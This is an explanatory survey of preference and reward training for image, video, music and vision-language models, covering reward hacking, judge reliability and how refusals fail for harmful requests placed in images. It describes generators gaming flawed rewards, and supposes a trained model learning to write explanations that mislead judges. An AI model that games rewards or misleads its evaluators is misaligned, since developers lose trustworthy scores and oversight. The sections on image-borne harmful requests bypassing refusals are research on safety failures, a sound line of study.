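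| Reward model | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language judge) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
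| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Reward models with similar accuracies can fail in different ways. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, but was right in 46 of the other 59. Because of these ties, it gives the generator almost no training signal to avoid artifacts. HPS always gave the two pictures different scores, but did little better than chance. The Aesthetic Score did worse than chance, so training on it could encourage artifacts.

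### What ArtifactReward changed

ArtifactReward, the last row in the table, is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It prompts an existing 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to say whether a picture contains artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The team refined the question without retraining the model. They started with a one-line question, collected pictures that the model misjudged, had a language model revise the question to address those mistakes, and kept the versions that worked best, using about 200 example pictures. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic style. ArtifactReward had an advantage in the 202-pair test because the team had tuned its question to make the distinction being tested.

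A fairer test of ArtifactReward is whether it improves training. The team added it to the existing rewards and evaluated the generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades each picture.

| Janus-Pro size and reward | Realism, reward alone | Realism, with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics, reward alone | Aesthetics, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 0.36 | – | 0.38 | – |
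| 1B, HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 1B, GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 1B, ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1B, HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.55 | – | 0.55 | – |
| 7B, HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 7B, GDino | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Realism rose in every case. Aesthetics fell when HPS was one of the rewards, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The gains were much smaller on a second benchmark, where the perceptual score for HPS and GDino together rose only from 0.448 to 0.449.

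The table also complicates the paper's account of reward hacking. All four flawed rewards improved the small model over the untrained one on both measures. In the larger model, HPS alone reduced realism from 0.55 to 0.47. A flawed reward may help a weak generator more than it hurts, while a strong generator has more quality to lose, but two model sizes are thin evidence for a general rule. Automatic judges did all the grading, so a study with human raters could produce different results.

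### Why the pictures become alike

A generator can also lose variety while each picture, taken alone, still looks good. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose a prompt leads to several types of picture, where type k has share w_k and average reward r_k. Training on the reward alone changes the shares according to

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\,(r_k-\bar r)$$

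where r̄ is the average reward over all the pictures. Any type with an above-average reward keeps growing, however small its lead.

For example, a generator might show elephants from the front in 60% of its pictures, with reward 0.80, and from the side in 40%, with reward 0.78. Side views fall to 8% after 100 units of training time and 1% after 200, and eventually vanish, even though nobody wanted fewer of them. The reward model scores each picture separately, so its scores don't reflect whether the last twenty were the same.

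This derivation leaves out the KL penalty. Under the formula for the optimal RLHF solution, a penalty of strength β stops the decline once the ratio of side to front views has been multiplied by e^(−0.02/β). Side views would settle at about 31% with β = 0.05, but would still fall to 8% with β = 0.01.

To remedy this, Liu and colleagues give rare pictures a bonus. They generate a group of pictures for one prompt, cluster them by visual similarity, and give each picture a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the size of the group and n is the size of the picture's cluster. In a group of 24, a picture in a cluster of 18 gets 1.15 units and one in a cluster of 6 gets 2.

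They also change when the model is constrained to stay close to the original. In their measurements, the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the variety between pictures. The usual KL penalty divides by the noise variance, which makes it weakest in those steps. Their version drops the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps.

The method produced 14% to 19% higher perceptual diversity than Flow-GRPO across two generators and two rewards, with slightly better quality scores. But Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, because they found that the penalty slowed improvement too much for a useful comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the method adds to a run with a normal KL penalty.

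### Remedies and their costs

The usual defence against reward hacking is the KL penalty, which slows training. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and evaluated it on metrics that the training didn't target.

| Training | GenEval (target) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
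| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The penalty preserved quality and diversity, but the run gained only a little over half as much on its target as the run without it. A penalty can also hold back new abilities. In a counting task, models trained on prompts with one to nine objects were tested on ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, a model trained without a penalty 28%, and one trained with a strong penalty 9%.

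How much the penalty lowers the score depends on the reward. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO, when trained on PickScore, reaches 23.41 without a penalty and 23.31 with one. The penalty's strength also needs tuning. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a setting of 10 gave high-quality pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each setting required a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

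An alternative is to add more rewards, which can work when the new reward detects something the others miss, as ArtifactReward does. If all the rewards miss the same flaw, combining them won't fix it, as happened with HPS and GDino. He et al. also found that giving the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward 10% of the weight each made a model learn text rendering much more slowly.

#### Penalising only suspicious pictures

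GARDO instead uses the extra reward models to flag pictures whose target reward is uncertain. For each picture, it calculates the share of the batch that the picture outscores on the target reward, then subtracts the average of its shares on the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If the target is text accuracy, a picture that outscores 90% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets an uncertainty of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty.

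The method makes three other changes:

- It periodically replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current one, so that the penalty doesn't hold training back for good.
- It multiplies the advantage of above-average pictures by their distance from the nearest other picture in the group. Poor pictures get no credit for being unusual, whereas under *DiverseGRPO*'s additive bonus they can.
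- It stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. If two pictures score 0.801 and 0.799, the division turns a meaningless difference into advantages of +1 and −1.

The last change requires no extra computation, but it was not enough by itself. In a run on text rendering, it raised the HPSv3 score from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the original model's 9.70.

GARDO matched the speed of unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the paper lists the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as "unseen" measures although the method uses both to decide which pictures to penalise. The method doesn't use HPSv3, and on GenEval the HPSv3 score still ended below the original model's. Moving the reference also lets the model drift further over time. Between steps 600 and 1,400 of GARDO's text-rendering run, text accuracy rose from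 0.92 to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

The Aesthetic Score did poorly in Hong and colleagues' artifact test, so an alarm that depends on it may miss duplicated limbs. He and colleagues say GARDO's main limitation is that it needs auxiliary reward models, and they leave open whether the method is practical for video.

#### Training on real data alongside the reward

A developer can keep the model close to real pictures and videos instead of comparing it with a frozen copy. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this DDRL. DDRL reverses the comparison in an ordinary KL penalty and uses real examples rather than the generator's own outputs, so the penalty grows when the model assigns those examples a low probability. In practice, the developer continues ordinary diffusion training on real data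 while the reward training runs.

Real data have the advantage of staying the same however far the generator drifts, but the developer needs a good dataset throughout the run, and the model will partly imitate whatever that dataset contains. DDRL may also make a separate fine-tuning step unnecessary. Ye and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained video model gave rewards about as high as starting from a fine-tuned one, with a diffusion loss of 0.119 for the pretrained start and 0.121 for the fine-tuned one.

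DDRL has been tested on an unusually large scale, with over a million GPU-hours of experiments and 10,000 human evaluations, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. NVIDIA used it in its Cosmos-Predict2.5 video model. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that limiting drift alone is not enough. Its method is meant to preserve the changes that resemble guidance, the standard technique for strengthening a prompt's effect during generation.

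### Why video labels favour stillness

With video, problems can arise in the human labels, before anyone trains a reward model. Labellers usually compare two clips generated for the same prompt from different random noise. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) reports that one clip is often clean but nearly still, while the other has the requested motion along with a flicker or a distorted limb. Labellers tend to choose the clean one. Each choice is reasonable, but training on many of them teaches the model to generate videos with less motion.

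Wu and colleagues collected such labels for 30,000 pairs of five-second clips, about 10,000 of which had a clear winner, and ran ordinary DPO. On prompts about human action, the score for amount of motion fell from 83.7 to 72.6, while visual quality, text match and temporal consistency all improved. A team that looked only at an overall score could easily miss the drop in motion.

Reward models can inherit the same preference. Wu and colleagues made frozen copies of 10,000 generated videos by repeating a single frame for the full five seconds. They scored each copy against its original with two leading video reward models, repeating the test with frames from four different points in the clip. VisionReward gave the frozen copy the higher score in 68% to 71% of cases, while VideoReward did so in only 18% to 20%.

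VideoReward and VisionReward both score several qualities separately. VideoReward takes a plain average of the scores, while VisionReward weights them using weights learned from people's overall choices. In VisionReward's data, those choices correlate negatively with the amount of object motion. Wu and colleagues call their analysis preliminary but suggest collecting labels for each quality separately. The frozen-copy test measures bias only in reward models, so the evidence about people comes from the drop in motion after DPO and the correlation in VisionReward's data.

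#### Matched pairs and one-second labels

Their fix first gives both clips the same motion. They make two copies of a real video, mix different noise into each until it makes up 65% to 80% of the result, and denoise both. Early denoising steps determine the overall movement, so both clips keep the real video's motion and differ mainly in details.

This preserved more of the motion but gave worse visual quality than ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to DPO training the model to get worse at denoising the whole rejected clip, even though most of it closely matches the real video. In a test on an image model, they blurred a central patch covering 6% of each picture and found that the model's error also rose in the untouched area, and rose further with more blur. DPO's push away from the rejected example can therefore outweigh its pull toward the preferred one, even in areas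 where the rejected example has no flaws.

They fixed this by labelling each second separately. With the noise-guessing scores s from Diffusion-DPO, the loss for clips a and b becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\sum_{f}\ell_f\,[s_f(a)-s_f(b)]\Bigr)$$

where ℓ_f is +1 if clip a is better in second f, −1 if clip b is better, and 0 for a tie. More than 60% of the pairs had winning and losing seconds on both sides, which a single label can't express.

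| Training | Amount of motion | Visual quality | Text match | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.7 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.154 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.6 | 0.172 | 0.355 | 0.239 |
| Matched pairs, one label per clip | 80.0 | 0.152 | 0.347 | 0.229 |
| DenseDPO: matched pairs, one label per second | 84.7 | 0.179 | 0.359 | 0.232 |

Viewers agreed that DenseDPO's clips had much more motion than those from ordinary DPO and were about as good in other respects. The last three columns are separate VisionReward scores, so VisionReward's skewed overall weighting doesn't affect them.

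DenseDPO used 10,000 labelled pairs where ordinary DPO used 30,000, but total annotation time was about the same because every second was labelled. Automatic labelling could reduce this work. Labels from OpenAI's o3 matched human labels on only 53% of whole clips but on 70% of one-second segments, and taking a majority vote over the segments raised the match on whole clips to 71%. Training on o3's segment labels gave results close to those from human labels, but used 5.5 times as many videos. o3 still mislabelled movements such as cartwheels, partly because one second is too short to show the whole action.

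When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model with DPO, training became unstable and the model showed reward hacking, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They had to train a small set of added weights instead and stop early.

### Music and sound effects

Rewards for sound generators also differ from what people like, and taste probably accounts for more of the difference. In *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron, Girgin and colleagues at Google fine-tuned MusicLM, which generates music as a sequence of audio tokens. They trained one version on automatic rewards for audio quality and for matching the text prompt, and another on 300,000 user choices between pairs of clips. Listeners preferred both versions to the original, and they liked a third version that combined the two approaches best.

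The automatic rewards helped but missed some of what users' choices reflected. Cideron and colleagues found that text match and audio quality explained only part of what listeners liked, and they attributed much of the rest to subjective taste. Developers can't easily write a rule for taste, so the practical solution was to keep collecting listeners' choices.

For sound effects, matching the prompt matters more. *Tango 2* (Majumder, Hung and colleagues, 2024) used preference pairs in which the losing clips lacked some of the requested sounds or had them in the wrong order. Training on these pairs with Diffusion-DPO improved both automatic scores and human ratings. Such pairs can teach a model to put a bark before a slammed door when the prompt asks for that order, but they provide little information about which of two correct clips sounds more natural.

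### Signs of reward hacking to watch for

| Medium | Signs | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Images, with a preference or aesthetic reward | Oversaturated colours; the same face, pose or viewpoint across seeds | Generate many pictures for one prompt and view them together |
| Images, with a detector or text-reading reward | Plain, centred objects; duplicated parts; noise and blurred backgrounds | Score pairs of clean and flawed pictures before training |
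| Video | Slower or smaller movements while quality scores rise | Track motion separately, and compare videos with frozen copies |
| Music and sound | Text-match and quality scores rise, but listeners no longer prefer the newer version | Run blind comparisons with people throughout training |

Some signs are easy to overlook because each picture seems harmless on its own. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, for example, treats an increase in blank white backgrounds as a symptom.

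*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares methods once they have reached the same reward, because hacking gets worse as training continues and a slower method would otherwise look safer than it is. It generates 64 images per prompt to measure drift and diversity, and disregards any measurement that relies on an encoder closely related to the one in the reward. A team using HPS as its reward should therefore be cautious about good PickScore results, since both models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

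## Preference training for models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model answers in text, so its output probabilities can be computed exactly and DPO works unchanged, with the image added to the prompt. Developers mostly use DPO to reduce hallucination, or describing things that aren't in the image. They collect pairs of answers to a question about an image, one accurate and one with invented details, and train the model to prefer the accurate one.

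The loss falls as it should, but the model can learn which answers people prefer without learning to check them against the picture.

### DPO without the pictures

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran DPO twice on Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 preference pairs from a dataset called Silkie. One run used the data as usual, and the other used it with every image deleted. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, which has 96 questions about images and uses GPT-4 to score each answer from zero to six. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

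Ordinary DPO achieved little. It raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28, and adding more preference pairs didn't help. On the larger LLaVA-1.5 7B, DPO increased the share of answers with hallucinations from 57% to 65%.

### How the wording gives away the answer

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, explain the problem by splitting the model's preference between two answers into a text part and an image part. With x for the question and m for the image,

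$$\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,m)}{p(y_l\mid x,m)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{text part}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,m)}{p(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x,m)}{p(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{image part}}$$

The text part is the preference the model would have if it saw only the question, and the image part is what seeing the image adds to that preference. DPO's loss depends only on the sum of the two parts, so training can lower the loss by changing either one.

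Suppose a photo shows a bicycle leaning against a wall, and the user asks what is leaning there. The preferred answer is "A bicycle." The rejected one is "A bicycle with a dog asleep in its basket." Someone who has never seen the photo can guess which answer won, because in a dataset meant to reduce hallucination the surprising extra detail is usually the mistake. Here are some invented probabilities for a reference model and two ways that training could go:

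| Model | "A bicycle", photo shown | Dog answer, photo shown | "A bicycle", no photo | Dog answer, no photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Learned from the photo | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Learned from the wording | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With the photo shown, both trained models have doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the other's. These are the same ratios as in the wifi pair, so with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.626 for both models. But the second model has the same four-to-one preference without the photo. If it is later shown a bicycle with a dog in its basket, its answer will probably leave out the dog.

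The wording is probably also easier to learn than the visual evidence, because the same cue recurs in thousands of pairs while the visual evidence differs each time.

A dataset can also teach a model to distrust one modality in general. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-VL 7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs, each built around an image of a passage that supports a false answer. The model followed misleading images less often afterwards. But it had already strongly favoured the text when shown an image followed by conflicting text, and DPO increased that bias.

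### Pairs that change the image

Wang and colleagues' repair, mDPO, adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One of them keeps the answer fixed and changes the picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w\mid m)-\log\rho(y_w\mid m')]\bigr)$$

Here m′ is a damaged version of the picture, and ρ is the probability ratio from the DPO loss. The words are identical on both sides, so their style can't affect the comparison. In the bicycle example, suppose the damaged photo is as uninformative as no photo. The model that learned from the photo has a ratio of 2 with the intact photo and 1 with the damaged one, which gives a loss of 0.659. The model that learned from the wording has a ratio of 2 with either photo, so its loss is 0.693, the same as before training.

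The other term is an anchor, −log σ(β log ρ(y_w | m) − δ), with δ set to 0. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the reference model. This counters DPO's tendency to make both answers less likely.

| Training of Bunny 3B | MMHalBench score | Answers with hallucinations, MMHalBench | Descriptions with invented objects, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
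| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with image pairs | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The largest gain was on questions with a false premise, such as asking about an object that isn't there. Bunny scored 0.83 on these before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. But on AMBER, another benchmark, the share of objects in the image that the model mentioned fell from 75.6% to 67.4%, so some of the improvement comes from the model saying less.

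Wang and colleagues got their best results when the damaged picture was a random crop of the original. When they used an unrelated picture instead, 40.7% of descriptions contained invented objects, perhaps because the two pictures were so easy to tell apart that the model learned little from comparing them.

### Doubts about the repair

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that mDPO's image term doesn't follow from DPO's mathematics. The constant Z cancels only between answers to the same prompt. The picture is part of the prompt, so two pictures have different constants, and mDPO leaves out the difference between them.

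SymMPO finds a similar picture and writes a correct answer for it too. It then trains on two ordinary pairs, in which the first answer should win with the first picture and the second answer with the second picture. Z cancels in both pairs. This also deals with the wording problem. Each answer wins once and loses once, so any preference based on wording alone helps with one pair and hurts equally with the other.

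When LLaVA-1.5 7B was trained on the same 21,400 image-question pairs with each method, SymMPO scored highest on MMHalBench at 2.89, followed by mDPO at 2.71 and plain DPO at 2.44. On Object HalBench, plain DPO did best, with invented objects in 12.9% of its descriptions, against 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the machine-written captions used to create their training data, which miss fine details. The captions can't be the whole explanation, since plain DPO also learned from answers based on them.

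Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit from mDPO in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, MISP-DPO, compares the right picture with three wrong ones at once, on the theory that a single wrong picture teaches the model to notice only one kind of mismatch. The image loss is log(1 + Σ e^(a_i)), where a_i = β(r_i − r_0), r_i is the answer's log-ratio with wrong picture i, and r_0 is its log-ratio with the right picture. With one wrong picture, this is mDPO's image term. The method picks wrong pictures that differ from the right one and from each other, using CLIP vectors that a small network has split into separate features.

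| Answers with hallucinations, MMHalBench | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0% | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 37.5% | 11.5% | 18.8% |
| mDPO | 49.8% | 14.9% | 21.3% |
| Three random wrong pictures | 36.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3% | 11.5% | 13.5% |

Plain DPO beat mDPO on all three models and tied with MISP-DPO on one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to mDPO, which ran with its original β of 0.1 while MISP-DPO used 0.5, and Li and colleagues found that their own method did poorly at 0.1. The training data may matter more than β. They used RLHF-V, in which people gave feedback on individual segments of an answer. If two answers differ mainly where one misreads the image, plain DPO is less able to learn the preference from general style instead of from the image.

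PEA-DPO is designed to make the damaged picture more useful. It makes 30 copies of the picture, each with a random 9% hidden, and keeps the copy whose CLIP vector is least like the original's, on the assumption that this copy has lost something important. The tested version also changes the loss by dropping the reference model, dividing log-probabilities by answer length, and no longer updating on a pair once the gap is large enough.

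On LLaVA-1.5 7B, Feng and colleagues' method raised the MMHalBench score from 2.11 to 3.02 and cut the share of descriptions with invented objects from 53.6% to 4.3%. The 13B model went from 2.42 to 3.16 and from 46.3% to 4.3%. The 7B model still scored 2.81 without the image pairs, so most of its gain came from elsewhere. Feng and colleagues took their answer pairs from RLAIF-V, an earlier project whose own model had already scored 3.00. Replacing the carefully masked pictures with completely black ones still gave 2.90. Image pairs seem to help, but good answer pairs look like the better place to start.

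### Preference labels from AI

People are slow at checking long descriptions against pictures, so developers often have a model do the labelling. If that model misreads the picture, training rewards invented detail.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) was an early attempt to help reward models that misread images. It adapted RLHF to LLaVA, which had been trained on only 150,000 synthetic conversations about images. The method gives the reward model extra facts along with the picture, such as a caption or the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A reward model that can't tell whether a picture contains a dog can then use the caption to find out. This helps only to a degree, because a caption describes only part of a picture. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the 7B version of the resulting model, LLaVA-RLHF, hallucinated on 66.7% of MMHalBench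 answers, against 56.2% for LLaVA-1.5 without preference training.

*RLAIF-V* (2024) replaced human labels with feedback from open models. The method splits each answer into separate claims, turns each claim into a question, and has a labelling model check them one by one. This reduced the rate of invented objects by 80.7% for LLaVA 1.5 and 76.8% for another model, OmniLMM. OmniLMM labelled its own answers, so its improvement suggests that a model checking single claims can catch errors it made when writing a full description, though it can't catch what it consistently misperceives. However, Liu and colleagues found that the LLaVA version's score on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, fell from 41.7% to 36.8%.

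### How reliable the judges are

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges of answers about images, with and without the image. GPT-4o chose the answer that people preferred 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. It chose correctly in 85.3% of cases when the more informative answer was right, but in only 26.3% when that answer was wrong. In examples the team examined, judges could answer the question correctly themselves and still pick the wrong answer because it had more detail.

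The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first correct both answers against the picture, merge the corrections into one text, and compare the original answers with that text. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8%, but it was still only 45.3% on the difficult cases. In a test on another model, BIRCH took about twice the computing time.

Newer judges have a related weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by showing them the same answer with and without an explanation. On average, adding an ordinary explanation reduced the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations mostly made the judges more lenient, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer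 who checked only accuracy would miss the change. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes its own explanations and could learn to use them to increase its reward.

The effect varies a lot by judge. The share of wrong answers rejected fell from 35.4% to 27.1% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 61.5% to 67.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling judges to be conservative helped some models and not others. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports some success with a separate checklist for each question, which brought an open 30-billion-parameter judge to 74.83 on a set of preference benchmarks, compared with 74.91 for GPT-5.4.

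Cai and colleagues found that blanking the image nearly always made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so judges do make at least some use of the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, warn about a common test that edits a picture so that a false claim becomes true and checks whether the verdict changes. A judge that uses the image can still fail this test because it didn't notice the edit. On a small set of 22 questions, Llama 3.2 Vision scored zero on the test, yet it detected a planted visual error every time when the picture was unedited. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend always running that second check as well.

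### Retraining without the images

The simplest check on a preference-trained model is still Wang and colleagues' experiment. A developer removes the images from the preference data and retrains from the same starting model, with the same pairs and settings. The developer then runs both versions on the same test, with images included. If they score about the same, the images added little to what the model learned from preference training, regardless of how the training curves looked. The check takes one extra training run, which is modest for 10,000 pairs.

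A match doesn't show that the finished model ignores images, because the model may still use what it learned about them before DPO. A match also depends on the test. A small difference is easy to miss with ninety-six questions, and a large one will be missed if a model can answer the questions by guessing, so false-premise questions are a good addition.

If the two versions do match, the developer still has to find out at what stage the model failed to use the image. *To See or To Please* (2026) distinguishes models that never detected the relevant detail, models that detected it but did not use it, and models in which it shifted the probabilities but not enough to change the answer. More preference pairs are unlikely to help in the first case, where the image encoder probably needs retraining.

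## Refusing harmful requests that involve images

A vision-language model built on a chat model that refuses harmful text requests well still mostly refuses when the harmful part of a request is in words, but it refuses much less reliably when the harmful part appears only in the image.

### Refusals follow the words more than the picture

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six were language models with an image encoder added later, and four were natively multimodal.

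The team took 472 harmful intentions and made 24 versions of each by crossing eight image conditions with three kinds of text. The model saw no image, a blank one, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, or the harmful request itself written inside an image in one of three styles. The text was either the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the picture. GPT-4o judged which answers were refusals. Averaged over the ten models, the refusal rates were:

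| Text of the request | No image | Blank image | Ordinary photo | Harmful picture | Harmful request printed in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 92.6% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Unrelated harmless question | 2.6% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 18.0% | 29.2% |
| Neutral request for steps | – | – | – | 65.3% | 87.5% |

When the text was harmful, changing the image had little effect on refusal rates on average, but there were exceptions. A harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL 7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%, while any image raised Qwen3-VL 2B's. The rates in the first row are high partly because the team kept only intentions that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text.

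The second row is weaker evidence that models overlook harmful pictures. The question was unrelated to the picture, so answering it was appropriate. Models also refused nearly as often with ordinary photographs as with harmful ones, so most of those refusals had little to do with harm.

The third row is the best test of whether a model refuses because of a picture. Models refused far more often when the image contained harmful words than when it showed a harmful scene, presumably because reading the words triggered refusals they had learned from text. But the refusal rate for harmful scenes ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5 9B, so some models reliably refuse because of a picture.

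### Safety neurons for text and for images

Li and colleagues then searched the models for the neurons behind these refusals. They define a neuron as a single channel in one component of one layer, which gives about a million per model.

They first trained a simple classifier on each component's activations to distinguish harmful requests that the model had refused from safe ones that it had answered. Sorting the examples by what the model did made the classifier less likely to pick out neurons that respond to, say, weapons in general. This left around 2,000 candidates per model.

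A candidate neuron might only correlate with refusal, so the team tested whether the highest-ranked ones affected it. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests and measured how much the probability of opening with a refusal phrase dropped. They counted it as a safety neuron if the drop was clearly larger than for 300 control neurons. Other neurons can take over when the main ones are suppressed, so the team held the confirmed neurons at their averages on safe requests and repeated the search twice. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the team found 76, 22 and 7 text safety neurons in the three rounds.

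| | Found with text | Found with images |
|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons per model | 48 to 130 | 0 to 9 |
| Change in refusal rate when disabled, on data like that used in the search | −9 to −33 points | −3 to −40 points |
| Change in refusal rate when disabled, on new data | −2 to −21 points | −6 to +4 points |

The few visual neurons mattered for images like those used in the search but had no consistent effect on new images. They probably respond to features of the search collection, in which 82.5% of the harmful images came from one dataset.

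When the request was neutral and the picture was harmful, disabling the text neurons also lowered the refusal rate, by 20 points on average, while disabling the visual neurons raised it by 5. So when a model refuses because of a picture, it seems to rely partly on the same neurons it uses for text.

A model can refuse harmful images even when the search finds no visual safety neurons in it, as Gemma 4 31B did for more than 90% of the harmful images used in the search. Its refusals may depend on many neurons acting together, on attention between tokens, or on the image encoder, none of which the method examines. The zero count for GLM-4.1V is even less informative, because that model refused only 5.7% of the images. The first-word measure can also register a change of phrasing as a change of decision. In Qwen3.5 9B, disabling the text neurons removed many stock refusal phrases but far fewer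 actual refusals.

#### Five directions against fifty

Li and colleagues also looked for the directions in the activations that best separate harmful inputs from safe ones, and removed progressively more of them. Refusals for text levelled off after about five directions, while refusals for images were still falling at 50. They conclude that text safety is concentrated in a few directions and visual safety is spread over many.

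The results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B weaken this contrast. Removing five text directions lowered the refusal rate by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7, so the effect levels off at five directions and text refusals survive without them. For images, removing five directions lowered the rate by 33 points and removing 50 lowered it by 53, but removing as many random directions lowered it by 11 and 25. The effect beyond chance therefore grew only from 22 to 28 points. The image measurements also cover just four models, all with an encoder added later, so the contrast is untested in natively multimodal models.

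### Is the problem where images are represented?

One explanation for why models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they include images is the modality gap, a separation between a model's image and text representations. Safety training taught the language model to refuse harmful inputs in the region where text lies. An image moves the input away from that region, so the model may not refuse.

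The explanation fits older models well. In an experiment described in *VLM-GUARD* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 7B complied with 15% of harmful text requests, and with 34% when the same requests came with a blank image. With the image, its activations for harmful and harmless requests were also harder to tell apart. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a handful of open models including LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, those with a larger modality gap gave more unsafe answers (correlation 0.71). The gap after pretraining, before any instruction tuning, also correlated with later unsafe answers (0.78). These correlations are only suggestive, because the models are few and differ in other ways.

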